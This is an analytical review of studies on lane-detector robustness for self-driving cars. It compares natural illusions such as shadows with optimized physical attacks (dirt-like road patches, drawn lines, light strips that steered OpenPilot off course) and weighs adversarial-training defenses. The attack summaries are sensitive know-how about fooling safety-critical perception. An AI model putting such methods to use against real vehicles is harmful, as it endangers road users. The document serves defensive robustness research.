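The attack scores come from Sato and Chen, who describe their 2021 study as the first large-scale test of lane detectors under physical attacks. They chose SCNN, UFLD, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT, each from a different family, and used public weights trained on TuSimple. The designs date from 2017 to 2020, so the results are for an older generation of detectors.

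Sato and Chen picked 30 clips at random from TuSimple's test set and attacked each one twice, once to push the detected lines left and once to push them right. This gave 60 scenarios. The attacker could alter an area of road as wide as the lane and 36 meters long.

Each attack adjusts a marking to shift the average sideways position of the lines the detector reports, weighted by the detector's confidence in each line. The white-box version of the Dirty Road Patch uses the model's internals to work out which change to the pattern would shift this average fastest. The black-box version estimates this from the model's outputs for many slightly different patches. Both versions use only gray tones and alter at most half of the patch's area, so that the result looks like dirt. The third attack draws a single line and, like the black-box patch, uses only the model's outputs, but it has far fewer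 options to search through.

| | LaneATT | SCNN | UFLD | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94% | 89% | 87% | 72% |
| Accuracy, white-box patch | 51% | 58% | 36% | 53% |
| Accuracy, black-box patch | 87% | 86% | 83% | 65% |
| Accuracy, drawn line | 78% | 72% | 58% | 68% |
| F1, clean | 88% | 75% | 77% | 50% |
| F1, white-box patch | 29% | 28% | 8% | 19% |
| F1, black-box patch | 77% | 69% | 72% | 42% |
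| F1, drawn line | 63% | 37% | 35% | 43% |

The white-box patch did by far the most harm, cutting F1 by 31 to 69 points. LaneATT kept the highest F1 under every attack, but it also started with the highest. PolyLaneNet lost the fewest points to the white-box patch, partly because its F1 started at only 50. Its relative drop (62%) was almost the same as SCNN's (63%).

With the drawn line, UFLD's accuracy fell from 87% to 58%. Extra lines alone cannot lower accuracy, so the detector must have lost or displaced real lines, or reported the drawn line in place of one of them.

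Small differences in the table mean little. Sato and Chen counted only the two lines beside the car, so 30 clips supply at most 60 labelled lines. At an F1 of 75%, the standard error is roughly

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) = 5.6 points.

### Weak attacks and robust detectors

A detector can keep a high score under attack because it is robust or because the attacker's search failed to find effective markings. Sato and Chen's driving simulations help distinguish these explanations. In each of 20 recorded highway drives, they tried to push the car to the left and to the right, and counted an attack as successful if the car moved more than 0.735 meters sideways within 2.5 seconds. They also tested markings optimized against one detector on the other three.

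The black-box patches made for UFLD succeeded against it in 48% of these runs. Patches made for LaneATT, SCNN and PolyLaneNet succeeded against UFLD more often, in 75%, 78% and 65% of runs. (The 2021 transfer chart gives 93% for UFLD's own patches, but the main results table gives 48%, as does Sato and Chen's *WIP*, the 2022 workshop version of the study.) UFLD was therefore vulnerable to such patches, and the search had failed to find the best ones. Its loss of only five F1 points under the black-box patch is weak evidence of robustness.

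The drawn line has the same problem. Lines made for PolyLaneNet succeeded against it in 48% of runs, while lines made for LaneATT succeeded in 90%. Sato and Chen suspect that the limits on color and area make the black-box patch hard to optimize. Doubling the number of search steps for PolyLaneNet only raised success in the intended direction from 25% to 27.5%.

Natural illusions avoid this difficulty because every detector sees the same images. A comparison between the two kinds of test is therefore between results on fixed images and results on markings optimized for each detector, and the effectiveness of that optimization varies.

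### Three detectors, two tests

*LanEvil* reports results under natural illusions for three of Sato and Chen's four detectors, and Zhang and colleagues repeat the figures in *LanEvil++*. The next table gives the drops in F1 in absolute points.

| Absolute drop in F1 | Natural illusions | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFLD | 8.08 | 77 − 8 = 69 | 77 − 72 = 5 | 77 − 35 = 42 |
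| LaneATT | 10.85 | 88 − 29 = 59 | 88 − 77 = 11 | 88 − 63 = 25 |
| SCNN | 11.49 | 75 − 28 = 47 | 75 − 69 = 6 | 75 − 37 = 38 |

Under natural illusions, UFLD has the smallest drop, followed by LaneATT and then SCNN. The white-box patch reverses this order. The drawn line mostly reverses it too, with UFLD having the largest drop. Taken alone, the white-box result would suggest that withstanding shadows makes a detector more vulnerable to patches, but the order under the black-box patch is mostly the same as under natural illusions.

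Dividing each drop by the clean score gives a different picture.

| Relative drop in F1 | Natural illusions | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 10.85 ÷ 53.80 = 20.2% | 59 ÷ 88 = 67.0% | 11 ÷ 88 = 12.5% | 25 ÷ 88 = 28.4% |
| SCNN | 11.49 ÷ 49.19 = 23.4% | 47 ÷ 75 = 62.7% | 6 ÷ 75 = 8.0% | 38 ÷ 75 = 50.7% |
| UFLD | 8.08 ÷ 31.65 = 25.5% | 69 ÷ 77 = 89.6% | 5 ÷ 77 = 6.5% | 42 ÷ 77 = 54.5% |

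Now the drawn line agrees fully with the natural ranking, and the black-box patch reverses it. The white-box patch agrees except that LaneATT and SCNN change places. (Correcting LanEvil's uneven averages changes the size of the natural drops but not their order in either table.)

The two studies also report accuracy, which natural illusions lowered by 4.05 points for SCNN, 4.44 for UFLD and 5.32 for LaneATT. With three detectors, the rank correlation is 1 − (sum of squared rank differences ÷ 4), so it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. For absolute F1 drops under the white-box patch, the ranks reverse from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1, so the squared differences sum to 8 and the correlation is −1.

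| Rank correlation with natural illusions | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop in F1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Relative drop in F1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute drop in accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Every possible value appears among the nine, and their average is 0.06. Someone could make the two kinds of robustness appear to go together by publishing only the results for the drawn line with relative drops, or appear to conflict by publishing only those for the white-box patch with absolute drops.

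The striking reversal under the white-box patch is mostly an effect of UFLD's clean scores. Its clean F1 was only 31.65 on simulated roads, which limited what it could lose there, but 77 on TuSimple. Suppose each detector had lost the same share to natural illusions but had started from its TuSimple score. The natural drops would then have been

- SCNN: 23.4% of 75 = 17.5 points,
- LaneATT: 20.2% of 88 = 17.7 points,
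- UFLD: 25.5% of 77 = 19.7 points.

This order is the same as under the white-box patch. The correlation has gone from perfectly negative to perfectly positive even though the detectors' responses did not change, but SCNN and LaneATT are too close for their order to mean much.

The reversal under the black-box patch is just as uncertain, because rounding alone could have produced it. Sato and Chen give scores in whole points, so UFLD's drop of 5 could be anything from 4 to 6, and SCNN's drop of 6 anything from 5 to 7.

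### Different models under the same names

Even a stable ranking would not answer the question, because the two studies share the detectors' designs but not their trained weights.

| | Natural illusions | Optimized markings |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 40,000 simulated frames | TuSimple's filmed highways |
| LaneATT's backbone | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Lines counted | All labelled lines | The two beside the car |
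| Disturbance | The same for every detector | Optimized for each detector |
| Highest to lowest clean F1 | LaneATT, SCNN, UFLD | LaneATT, UFLD, SCNN |

Adversarially trained classifiers show that training can greatly change a model's robustness even when its design stays the same. The UFLD model that lost a quarter of its F1 to shadows and reflections was trained without any images of real roads, while the one that a patch reduced to an F1 of 8% was trained only on real roads. It is not known how either model would have performed on the other's test.

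The attacks aim to push the detected lines sideways together, and the loss of F1 is a side effect. Sato and Chen show an attacked image in which PolyLaneNet's lines stay parallel to the real ones but receive a lower accuracy score than SCNN's, which bend sharply. Ranking the detectors by F1 may therefore give a different order from ranking them by how well the attack achieved its aim.

### How many detectors a real test would need

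With three detectors, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six and reverse perfectly one time in six. A standard approximation gives the number needed to detect a true correlation *r* with 80% power, meaning that four studies out of five would find it, at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh(*r*))².

For a correlation of 0.5, artanh(*r*) is 0.549, so

*n* = 3 + (2.80 ÷ 0.549)² = 3 + 26 = 29 detectors.

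| True correlation | Detectors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

Attacking all seven detectors in LanEvil++ would be a useful start, but a sample of seven is only large enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.9 or stronger. If the true correlation were 0.5, the result would probably not be statistically significant, and readers could mistake that for evidence of independence.

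Controlling for clean scores raises the required number of detectors from 29 to 30. The formula also assumes that the detectors are independent. Six versions of GFSR with different backbones would count as fewer than six independent detectors because they share a design and training data. A convincing sample would need detectors from all five families.

The amount of computation would be manageable. Sato and Chen used 200 optimization steps per marking, so white-box patches for 60 scenarios and 29 detectors would take 60 × 200 × 29 = 348,000 steps, and many lane detectors process a hundred or more images per second. Adapting the attack to each detector's output format would probably take more work, because the average line position must be computed from pixel probabilities in one family of detectors and from curve coefficients in another.

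### Later tests that come close

No published study appears to have tested the same lane-detector weights under both natural illusions and optimized markings. LanEvil and LanEvil++ mention attacks that imitate lane lines but place them outside their scope.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, built software that could do something similar, because it adds 20 natural corruptions and several kinds of attack to the same driving scenes in CARLA. They trained CLRNet on CARLA images and tested it in eight kinds of scene, such as a left turn or another car cutting in. Its average accuracy was 91.5% on unaltered images, 83.8% under PGD and 73.7% under FGSM, which changes all the pixels in a single step. But they tested the natural corruptions, such as snow and fog, only on object detectors, so their results can't be used to compare the effects of corruptions and attacks on CLRNet.

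The attack results call for caution. PGD normally does more harm than FGSM because it repeats the kind of step that FGSM takes once, but here FGSM did more harm. Most of that difference comes from two scenes. In left turns, FGSM cut accuracy from 90.9% to 31.6%, while PGD left it at 78.4%. Both attacks also edit the camera image directly, which nobody could do with a marking on the road.

In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic attacked SCNN and three other segmentation networks in the MetaDrive driving simulator. They used only scenarios that the car completed without the attack. In one version of the attack, they pasted a patch at a fixed place in the camera image, and it disrupted lane detection as soon as it appeared. In the other, more realistic version, they rendered the patch on the road, so the car approached it as it would a real one.

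Blazevic and colleagues used weights trained on CULane. Anyone could score the same weights on CULane's Night and Shadow subsets and compare the results with their results under attack. Four networks would be too few to establish a correlation, and the subsets have no paired clean images, but both sets of results would at least come from the same trained models.

The closest example of testing one model under both natural illusions and optimized markings involves a model that plans the car's path, rather than a lane detector. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that under six common corruptions, including frost, snow and noise, the model's planned path was closer to the correct one after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The six corruptions did not include illusions, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would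 handle a shadow that resembles a lane line.

### Shadows that an attacker places

*LanEvil* includes natural strips of sunlight inside shadows, and *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tests optimized ones. These strips therefore allow a closer comparison than dirt-patterned patches do.

The attack's search program scored each candidate strip by how many of three detectors (CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet) mistook it for a lane line, and by

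overlap = strip pixels that the detector marks as lane line ÷ all pixels in the strip.

This ratio measures the error of detecting a strip as a lane, which LanEvil's published scores combine with other errors. A detector that only misses real paint in the shade gets an overlap of zero. Applying the ratio to LanEvil's natural railing shadows would allow a direct comparison between them and optimized markings.

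All three detectors detected strips as lane lines when the strips had roughly the width and direction of real markings. CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet did so over a wide range of positions, while HybridNets did so mainly when the strip was close to the center line or the curb. Moderate changes to the position and angle of one successful strip made little difference. The strips that were not detected as lane lines were mostly short or narrow and hardly brighter than the road.

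These results suggest that the search mattered less here than it does for a Dirty Road Patch. If many positions and angles work, some strips that fall through an ordinary railing should work too, and a detector's failure rate on random strips would be a fair guide to how vulnerable it is to chosen ones. The researchers don't report a success rate for strips drawn at random from the whole range, which would test this directly.

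CLRerNet fails despite scoring within half a point of GFSR on CULane's Shadow subset, so a high score there evidently does not rule out mistaking light for paint. The score may mostly reflect the separate skill of finding darkened lines.

The researchers attribute the errors to shadow removal, a processing step that brightens dark areas and may leave bright strips that look like paint. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because the search runs the three detectors on the edited images without comparing versions with and without shadow removal. A simpler explanation is that a long bright strip on dark asphalt looks like a lane line.

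A false line did not always cause a driving error. In simulations with OpenPilot, a single strip never caused the car to leave its lane, because the system fell back on the real lines or the curb. Two parallel strips did, because together they looked like a complete lane. With the longest strips, the attack succeeded in 93% of combinations of scenario and speed. Tire marks also come in pairs, and a railing casts several parallel shadows, so counting false lines one at a time could understate the danger of natural illusions.

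On a miniature road, brighter strips of light misled OpenPilot sooner. The camera traveled 63.5 centimeters before the first error with the dimmest light and about 10 centimeters with the brightest. Severity levels are meant to capture graded effects like this one, and natural sunlight also varies in brightness.

The full-size test is less representative because the researchers marked a lane 1.6 meters wide, narrower than the Honda Civic they drove. The car followed the strips into cardboard barriers, but an ordinary lane might have given the system better information to use instead. In a separate study with simulated driving videos, 83.6% of participants did not notice the strips, so a driver might not be ready to correct the error.

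### Imitation as a shared weakness

Painted lines also fall between natural illusions and optimized markings. Sato and Chen cite earlier experiments in which a few small stickers, or lines projected from a drone at night, misled a Tesla Model S. Other researchers painted black strips that resemble skid marks. Such a strip could look identical to a real tire mark on camera, in which case a detector that follows the strip will also follow the tire mark.

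Detectors plausibly share a tendency, therefore, to mistake anything shaped like a lane line for a real one, whether it occurs naturally or someone drew it. If so, robustness to natural features that look like lane lines should predict robustness to drawn lines, and robustness to features that only hide lines should predict it less well. LanEvil's categories allow a rough check.

| Relative drop in F1 | LaneATT | SCNN | UFLD |
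|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.4% |
| Traffic obstruction | 11.3% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Shadow | 20.1% | 29.3% | 27.9% |
| Reflection | 27.1% | 26.1% | 35.2% |
| Sato and Chen's drawn line | 28.4% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

The three detectors rank in the same order under road damage, which includes cracks and tire marks, as under the drawn line. They rank differently under shadows, even though shadows contain the closest imitations of paint. The shadow ranking matches the drawn-line ranking no better than the traffic ranking does, although traffic does not imitate paint. LaneATT loses the smallest share in four of the five rows, which may only mean that it is the strongest of the three detectors.

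LaneATT loses its advantage in driving, where rankings based on image scores can be wrong. The drawn line moved the car in the intended direction in 90% of LaneATT's runs, 83% of UFLD's, 58% of SCNN's and 30% of PolyLaneNet's. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT's straight candidate lines make it more likely to detect a straight line on the road as a lane line. They also suggest that it may have overfit to TuSimple's bright, high-contrast images and so performed poorly on the duller ones in the driving test. Overfitting would also cause errors in natural conditions such as dim light or worn paint, while a bias toward straight lines would matter mainly for features that look like lines.

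Sato and Chen propose that UFLD relies too much on local detail, while SCNN may check whether a line fits the rest of the road. Their explanation for UFLD is hard to reconcile with its designers' claim that it uses the whole image. These attacks provide no direct evidence for either account. PolyLaneNet's low figure is partly due to its bias toward straight lines, which helps on mostly straight highways. The lines made to attack LaneATT show that PolyLaneNet was less resistant than the attack made for it suggested.

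A fair test of the hypothesis needs a control missing from the published attacks: an ordinary painted line whose position has not been optimized. In an editable simulator, researchers could test the same detectors on four versions of one scene, containing a railing's shadow, a plain painted line, an optimized line, and a parked car that hides the paint. If the detectors' shared weakness is mistaking imitations for lane lines, those that mark the shadow as a line should also mark both painted lines, regardless of how they perform when the car hides the real one. A fifth version with a Dirty Road Patch would show whether the weakness extends to patterns that mislead a detector without looking like a line.

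## Training experiments that cross from one disturbance to another

Comparing two copies of a detector that differ only in their training directly tests whether one kind of robustness leads to the other. If a detector fails on shadows and on road patches for the same reason, training that fixes one failure should also reduce the other.

The main driving experiments train models on adversarial attacks and test them under natural conditions, and their results seem at first to conflict. Adversarial training made two lane detectors slightly worse under LanEvil's illusions but made a driving model better under snow, frost and noise.

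### Training on small pixel changes

Both experiments rely on PGD (projected gradient descent), which looks for the most harmful small change to an image. Let *δ* be the change so far, *α* the step size and *ε* the most that any pixel value may change. Each step computes

new *δ* = clip(*δ* + *α* × sign(*g*)).

Here *g* is the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would increase the model's error. The clip function limits each entry of the result to between −*ε* and *ε*. Kireev and colleagues formulate adversarial training as minimizing the average, over all images, of the largest loss that any permitted *δ* can cause.

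For classifiers, the usual limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Road markings change pixels far more than that. If asphalt has a brightness of 0.3 and white paint 0.9, a fake line changes each pixel it covers by 0.6, about 19 times the limit.

The total size of the change can still be similar. A shadow that darkens 1% of a TuSimple image by 0.3 makes a change of length 50. A full-strength PGD change to the whole image has a length of

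(8 ÷ 255) × √2,764,800 = 52.

PGD makes faint changes across the whole image, whereas a shadow or patch makes a strong change in one place. A detector can learn to ignore faint patterns everywhere without learning anything about a strong pattern on the road.

Sato and Chen instead limit the color and area of the Dirty Road Patch. The patch also has to keep working as the car approaches, while PGD computes a new pattern for every image. Training on small pixel changes is therefore a weak substitute for training on road patches.

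In universal adversarial training, a single pattern has to work on many images, as a road patch does. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that it seemed to raise classifiers' accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions slightly, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it. The defenses compared on LanEvil do not include universal adversarial training.

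### PGD training on LanEvil

*LanEvil* compares the researchers' own defense with five existing ones on LaneATT and UFLD, both with a ResNet-18 backbone. The existing defenses are PGD training, cutout (which blanks out part of an image), copy-paste (which adds objects from other images), random color changes, and MixUp (which blends pairs of images).

With PGD training, accuracy under illusions was 1.45 points lower than with ordinary training. The compared defenses gained 1.24 points on average, but it is unclear which methods that average covers. If it covered all five existing defenses, the four besides PGD would have gained

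(5 × 1.24 + 1.45) ÷ 4 = 1.9 points

on average, which does not fit the statement that their gains were typically below 1.5. The figures do fit if the average leaves out PGD or includes the researchers' own method. In either case, the four simpler defenses gained a little over a point each on average, and PGD training lost slightly more than that.

*LanEvil* concludes that environmental illusions differ from conventional adversarial noise and need their own defenses. That may be right, but the paper does not report a basic check of whether the PGD-trained detectors had become harder to attack, either with PGD or with a patch. If they had not, there was no adversarial robustness to carry over to shadows.

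They also do not report these detectors' accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and this alone could explain the loss. With ordinary training, LaneATT scores 78.9% on clean images and 73.5% under illusions, a drop of about 5.3 points. Suppose PGD training lowered the clean score by three points, to 75.9%, and the score under illusions by 1.45 points, to 72.1%. The drop would then be only 3.8 points, so the detector would be more robust by that measure even though it scored worse under illusions.

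The strength of the training is also unknown, because *LanEvil* does not give the value of *ε*. In Kireev and colleagues' tests on small photographs, whether adversarial training helped against corruptions depended on this value. When *ε* is small, a single attack step per image is enough, so training takes only about twice as much computation as usual. Repeating the LanEvil test at several values of *ε* would therefore be practical.

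Better tuning might remove LanEvil's loss of 1.45 points, but a large gain seems unlikely, because Kireev and colleagues found almost no benefit on larger photographs even with well-tuned training.

### Attention Area Mixing

LanEvil's own defense, Attention Area Mixing (AAM), trains a detector on the scenery that distracts it. It has five steps.

1. Run the detector on a set of images and mark an image as hard if its accuracy or F1 is below the average for the dataset.
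2. For each hard image, compute an attention map, which shows how strongly the features at each position influence the detection loss.
3. Blur the map, keep the areas above a threshold, and discard small fragments.
4. Compare the remaining areas with the labelled lane lines. Cut out a rectangle around each area that overlaps them too little, and store it.
5. Blend a randomly chosen rectangle into each training image, at a place that depends on where its lane lines are.

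If the detector attends closely to a stretch of railing, for example, AAM pastes that railing into other images without adding a lane line to their labels, so the detector is penalized for reporting one there. AAM resembles adversarial training because it chooses its rectangles based on the model's mistakes. But it pastes ordinary scenery, and its changes are local and can be large, like the illusions.

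AAM raised accuracy under illusions by 3.76 points, again averaged over LaneATT and UFLD. In *LanEvil++*, Zhang and colleagues present AAM++, which raised it by 4.23 points. AAM++ also cuts out rectangles that receive little attention. It pastes low-attention rectangles onto high-attention regions, and high-attention rectangles onto low-attention regions. According to the printed formula, the low-attention rectangles contain few or no lane lines, so they are mostly plain background. When one is pasted over a lane line that the model relies on, it hides part of the line, but the label stays the same. AAM therefore seems to train models mainly to handle imitations of lane lines, and the addition in AAM++ to handle hidden ones.

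The scores do not confirm that AAM works this way, because the reported gains are in TuSimple accuracy, which does not count false lines, the error that the pasted railing should discourage. A detector that learned to ignore every fence shadow would gain no accuracy if it had already placed the real lines correctly.

The gains are also surprisingly large. Ordinary LaneATT and UFLD lose 4.9 points to illusions on average, so AAM++ would recover 87% of the loss if clean accuracy stayed the same. Clean accuracy probably rose too, so part of the gain may be a general improvement in lane detection.

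The same question applies to another table in the paper, for which Zhang and colleagues varied the two attention thresholds and the mixing ratio. LaneATT's accuracy changed by only about 0.6 points each time, but it was about 89% to 90%, with an F1 of 83% to 84%. In the main results, its clean accuracy is 78.9% and its clean F1 is 53.8%. A gain of about four points is too small to explain the difference, so the test must have used different images or a different version of the detector.

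### The unnamed source of the hard images

Neither paper states which images supply the hard examples. Both define "hard" as below the dataset's mean, but the dataset could be LanEvil's training set, which has no designed illusions, or its test set, which consists mostly of images with them.

If the rectangles came from the training set, the gain would be strong evidence that learning to ignore ordinary roadside clutter transfers to shadows and tire marks the detectors had never seen. If they came from the test set, the detectors would have trained on parts of the test images. Even a few rectangles could matter, because the same crack may appear in many consecutive frames of a drive.

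The hard examples used to train Zhang and colleagues' defense for vision-language driving models may have come from the test set. The defense learns a short text to place before each question. On hard examples, training pushes the model toward the answer "I will focus on the factors affecting the road", which the researchers say is meant to direct it to the illusion area. These examples must therefore contain illusions, yet LanEvil++ provides only a test set for vision-language models. The researchers may have rendered extra clips, but they do not mention any. For the lane detectors, the hard images could still come from the training set.

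The size of the gain adds to the doubt. The combined image and text defense raised the GPT scores of DriveLM and Dolphins by 3.82 points under illusions, and the other defenses raised them by 1.93. Illusions had lowered the two models' scores by only 1.9 points on average, so with the combined defense the models scored higher with illusions than the original models did without them. This suggests that the defense improved the models' answers in general or made them familiar with the test, and did not only make them more robust.

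Publishing the list of source images would settle the matter for both defenses. Until then, the 3.76 and 4.23 points are weaker evidence than the 1.45-point loss from PGD training, which did not depend on hard images.

### From illusions to snow, blur and compression

Zhang and colleagues also tested their defense against disturbances other than illusions: weather effects, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, noise, JPEG compression and sensor faults. With AAM++, LaneATT's accuracy stayed between 74% and 88%. AAM++ scored higher than the other defenses under every disturbance, by one to two points on several, including snow and Gaussian blur.

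Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the defense improves robustness in general and does not overfit to illusions. The results show that training on local distractions did no obvious harm under whole-image corruptions. But AAM++'s lead over the average of the other defenses was smaller here than under illusions, where it was about three points. A detector that had simply become better on clean images could show the same pattern. The upper end of the range, 88%, is also nine points above LaneATT's clean average in the main results, so the absolute scores do not measure how much each corruption lowered accuracy.

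The written results do not give separate scores for the PGD-trained LaneATT. Its scores under noise and snow would matter most here, because they would show whether the training that failed on shadows had helped with other disturbances.

### Adversarial training of a whole driving model

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* applies adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, two models that turn camera images into a planned path. UniAD has five connected modules, which track objects, map the road, predict motion, predict which space will be occupied and plan the path. The training method, MA2T, adds PGD noise to the images and to the signals passing between modules, choosing all of it to raise the model's total loss. Every 100 batches, MA2T adjusts the weight of each module's loss so that no module dominates the training.

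The tests use nuScenes, a dataset of real drives filmed with six cameras. The main score is the average distance between the planned path and the correct one over the next three seconds, so lower is better. The table compares MA2T with the average of four ordinary kinds of adversarial training.

| Planning error, in meters | Normal training | Ordinary adversarial training | MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|
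| UniAD, clean images | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| UniAD, PGD attack | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 |
| VAD, clean images | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| VAD, PGD attack | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

This experiment includes the check missing from LanEvil, and UniAD passes it, since MA2T cut UniAD's error under attack by 0.71 meters. The VAD results are less convincing. After MA2T, VAD planned better under attack than on clean images, which suggests a weak attack or a mistake in the figures. The text also gives VAD's improvement as 0.58 meters, but the largest improvement for VAD in the table of white-box attacks is 0.11 meters.

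The researchers then tested an MA2T-trained model under contrast changes, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of noise. They report that it did consistently better than the normally trained model and the other adversarially trained ones, with an average error 0.15 meters lower. They do not state which of those models the 0.15 meters is relative to, or whether the MA2T-trained model was UniAD or VAD.

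If the comparison is with normally trained UniAD, the corruptions did much less harm after MA2T. The clean error had risen by 0.20 meters, so the extra error caused by corruption shrank by 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 meters. But the model planned worse in good conditions. Its average error over all driving would fall only if the share *p* of driving under such corruptions satisfied

0.15 × *p* > 0.20 × (1 − *p*),

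which means more than 57%.

The average improvement of 0.15 meters over six corruptions could also come from only a few of them. An improvement of 0.45 meters on each of the two kinds of noise would produce that average even with no change on the other four. The researchers call the benefit consistent, which is evidence against so extreme a case, but the only number they give is the average. They also drove both models in CARLA, but only with adversarial noise, so it is not known whether MA2T helps a car drive through snow.

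### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | LanEvil | MA2T |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LaneATT and UFLD | UniAD and VAD |
| Task | Locate lane lines in one image | Plan a path from six cameras |
| Training noise | Ordinary PGD, strength not given | PGD on images and between modules, strength tuned |
| Natural disturbances | Shadows, reflections, road damage, traffic | Contrast, frost, snow, spatter, noise |
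| Result | Accuracy 1.45 points lower | Error 0.15 meters lower |

The results may not conflict, because LanEvil tested ordinary PGD training, and MA2T outperformed ordinary adversarial training under corruption. The MA2T paper gives no separate figure showing that ordinary adversarial training helped in snow or noise. It raised UniAD's error on clean images by 0.34 meters, so it may have been no more useful in the MA2T tests than on LanEvil.

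Tuning could account for part of the difference. The MA2T researchers tried five noise levels for the images and for each connection between modules. UniAD's error under attack was 2.17 meters with no noise on the images, 1.72 at the middle level, and 2.03 at the highest. Much the same group wrote both papers in 2024. Adversarial training was the new method in one paper, where it was tuned this way, and a baseline for their own method to beat in the other.

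The results may also depend on the task. A lane detector loses accuracy as soon as it misses a line, but a planner can often stay on a sensible path by following the road's edge or other vehicles. A small change in planning error is therefore weak evidence of how well the model detected the lane lines.

The difference in disturbances probably matters most. Snow, spatter and noise make small changes across the whole image, much as PGD does. A fence shadow is a single strong shape that can look like a lane marking, and PGD training does not teach a detector to tell the two apart. This explanation agrees with the frequency-based account of classifiers, in which adversarial training helps most against noise and blur.

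A study of object detection supports the idea that the benefit depends on the disturbance. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K driving scenes with adversarial contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent an image and its attacked copy similarly. Performance rose by about 5% both on clean images and under corruptions overall, but fell under snow and fog. The gain under corruptions was no larger than the gain on clean images, so it may not reflect greater robustness. The drop under snow is also a reason to want MA2T's results broken down by corruption.

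Testing the PGD-trained LaneATT on MA2T's six corruptions and driving the MA2T-trained UniAD through LanEvil's scenes would separate these explanations. Both tests are practical because software for the corruptions is public and the researchers have already connected UniAD to CARLA.

### No test in the opposite direction

No published experiment appears to have trained a lane detector on natural conditions and then attacked it with road markings optimized against the retrained detector. This is the most important test for a carmaker that hopes training on footage of shadows and rain will also give some protection against deliberate deception.

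Several studies produced models suitable for testing against attacks, but tested them only on natural conditions or on changes in the camera's view. LanEvil reports no attack on its versions of LaneATT and UFLD trained with AAM. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (Lian, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) altered CULane images to imitate the view from cameras on the side of a vehicle, using generative AI to fill the gaps. Training on these images improved SCNN and UFLDv2, including in shadows, but the aim was to adapt them to a new camera position. The steering model that learned from perturbed images, and then completed every run in rain and low sun, was not tested against an attack either.

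*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) comes closer. It leaves the detector unchanged and trains a separate program to reject false lines among those the detector proposes. The false examples are generated curves, not attacks, that start on a real lane line and drift away from it with distance. The researchers then tested the program against adversarial patches, so the experiment did cross from one kind of disturbance to another. But they also used adversarial training, and the published design does not isolate what the generated curves contributed. A program trained on drifting curves might also accept a railing's shadow that runs parallel to the lane.

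*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* provides indirect evidence. The researchers took images in which an optimized strip of sunlight had fooled a detector, applied common corruptions as a defense, and counted how often the false line disappeared. Gaussian noise and median blur almost never removed it. Reducing the number of colors removed it in at most about 18% of cases. The heaviest JPEG compression removed 39% to 45% of the false lines but visibly ruined the image, and milder settings typically removed less than 25%.

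The strips thus survive the kinds of disturbance that noise training uses, as expected of a large, bright shape. This makes it doubtful that training on noise or blur would fix the error, but it might still work, because training changes the detector while a filter changes only the image. The researchers did not train on the strips themselves. Light through an ordinary railing makes similar strips, so training on strips at random positions and testing on optimized ones would be a direct version of the missing experiment.

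Such a test would have to repeat the attacker's search after the training. An old patch that no longer works shows only that the detector has changed, and a new search may find another that does. The test would also need many runs. To detect a fall in the attack's success rate from 50% to 40% with 80% power takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² = 384 runs

for each version of the detector, if the runs are independent. With 60 runs, as many as there were scenarios in Sato and Chen's image test, only a fall of about 25 points would be reliably visible.
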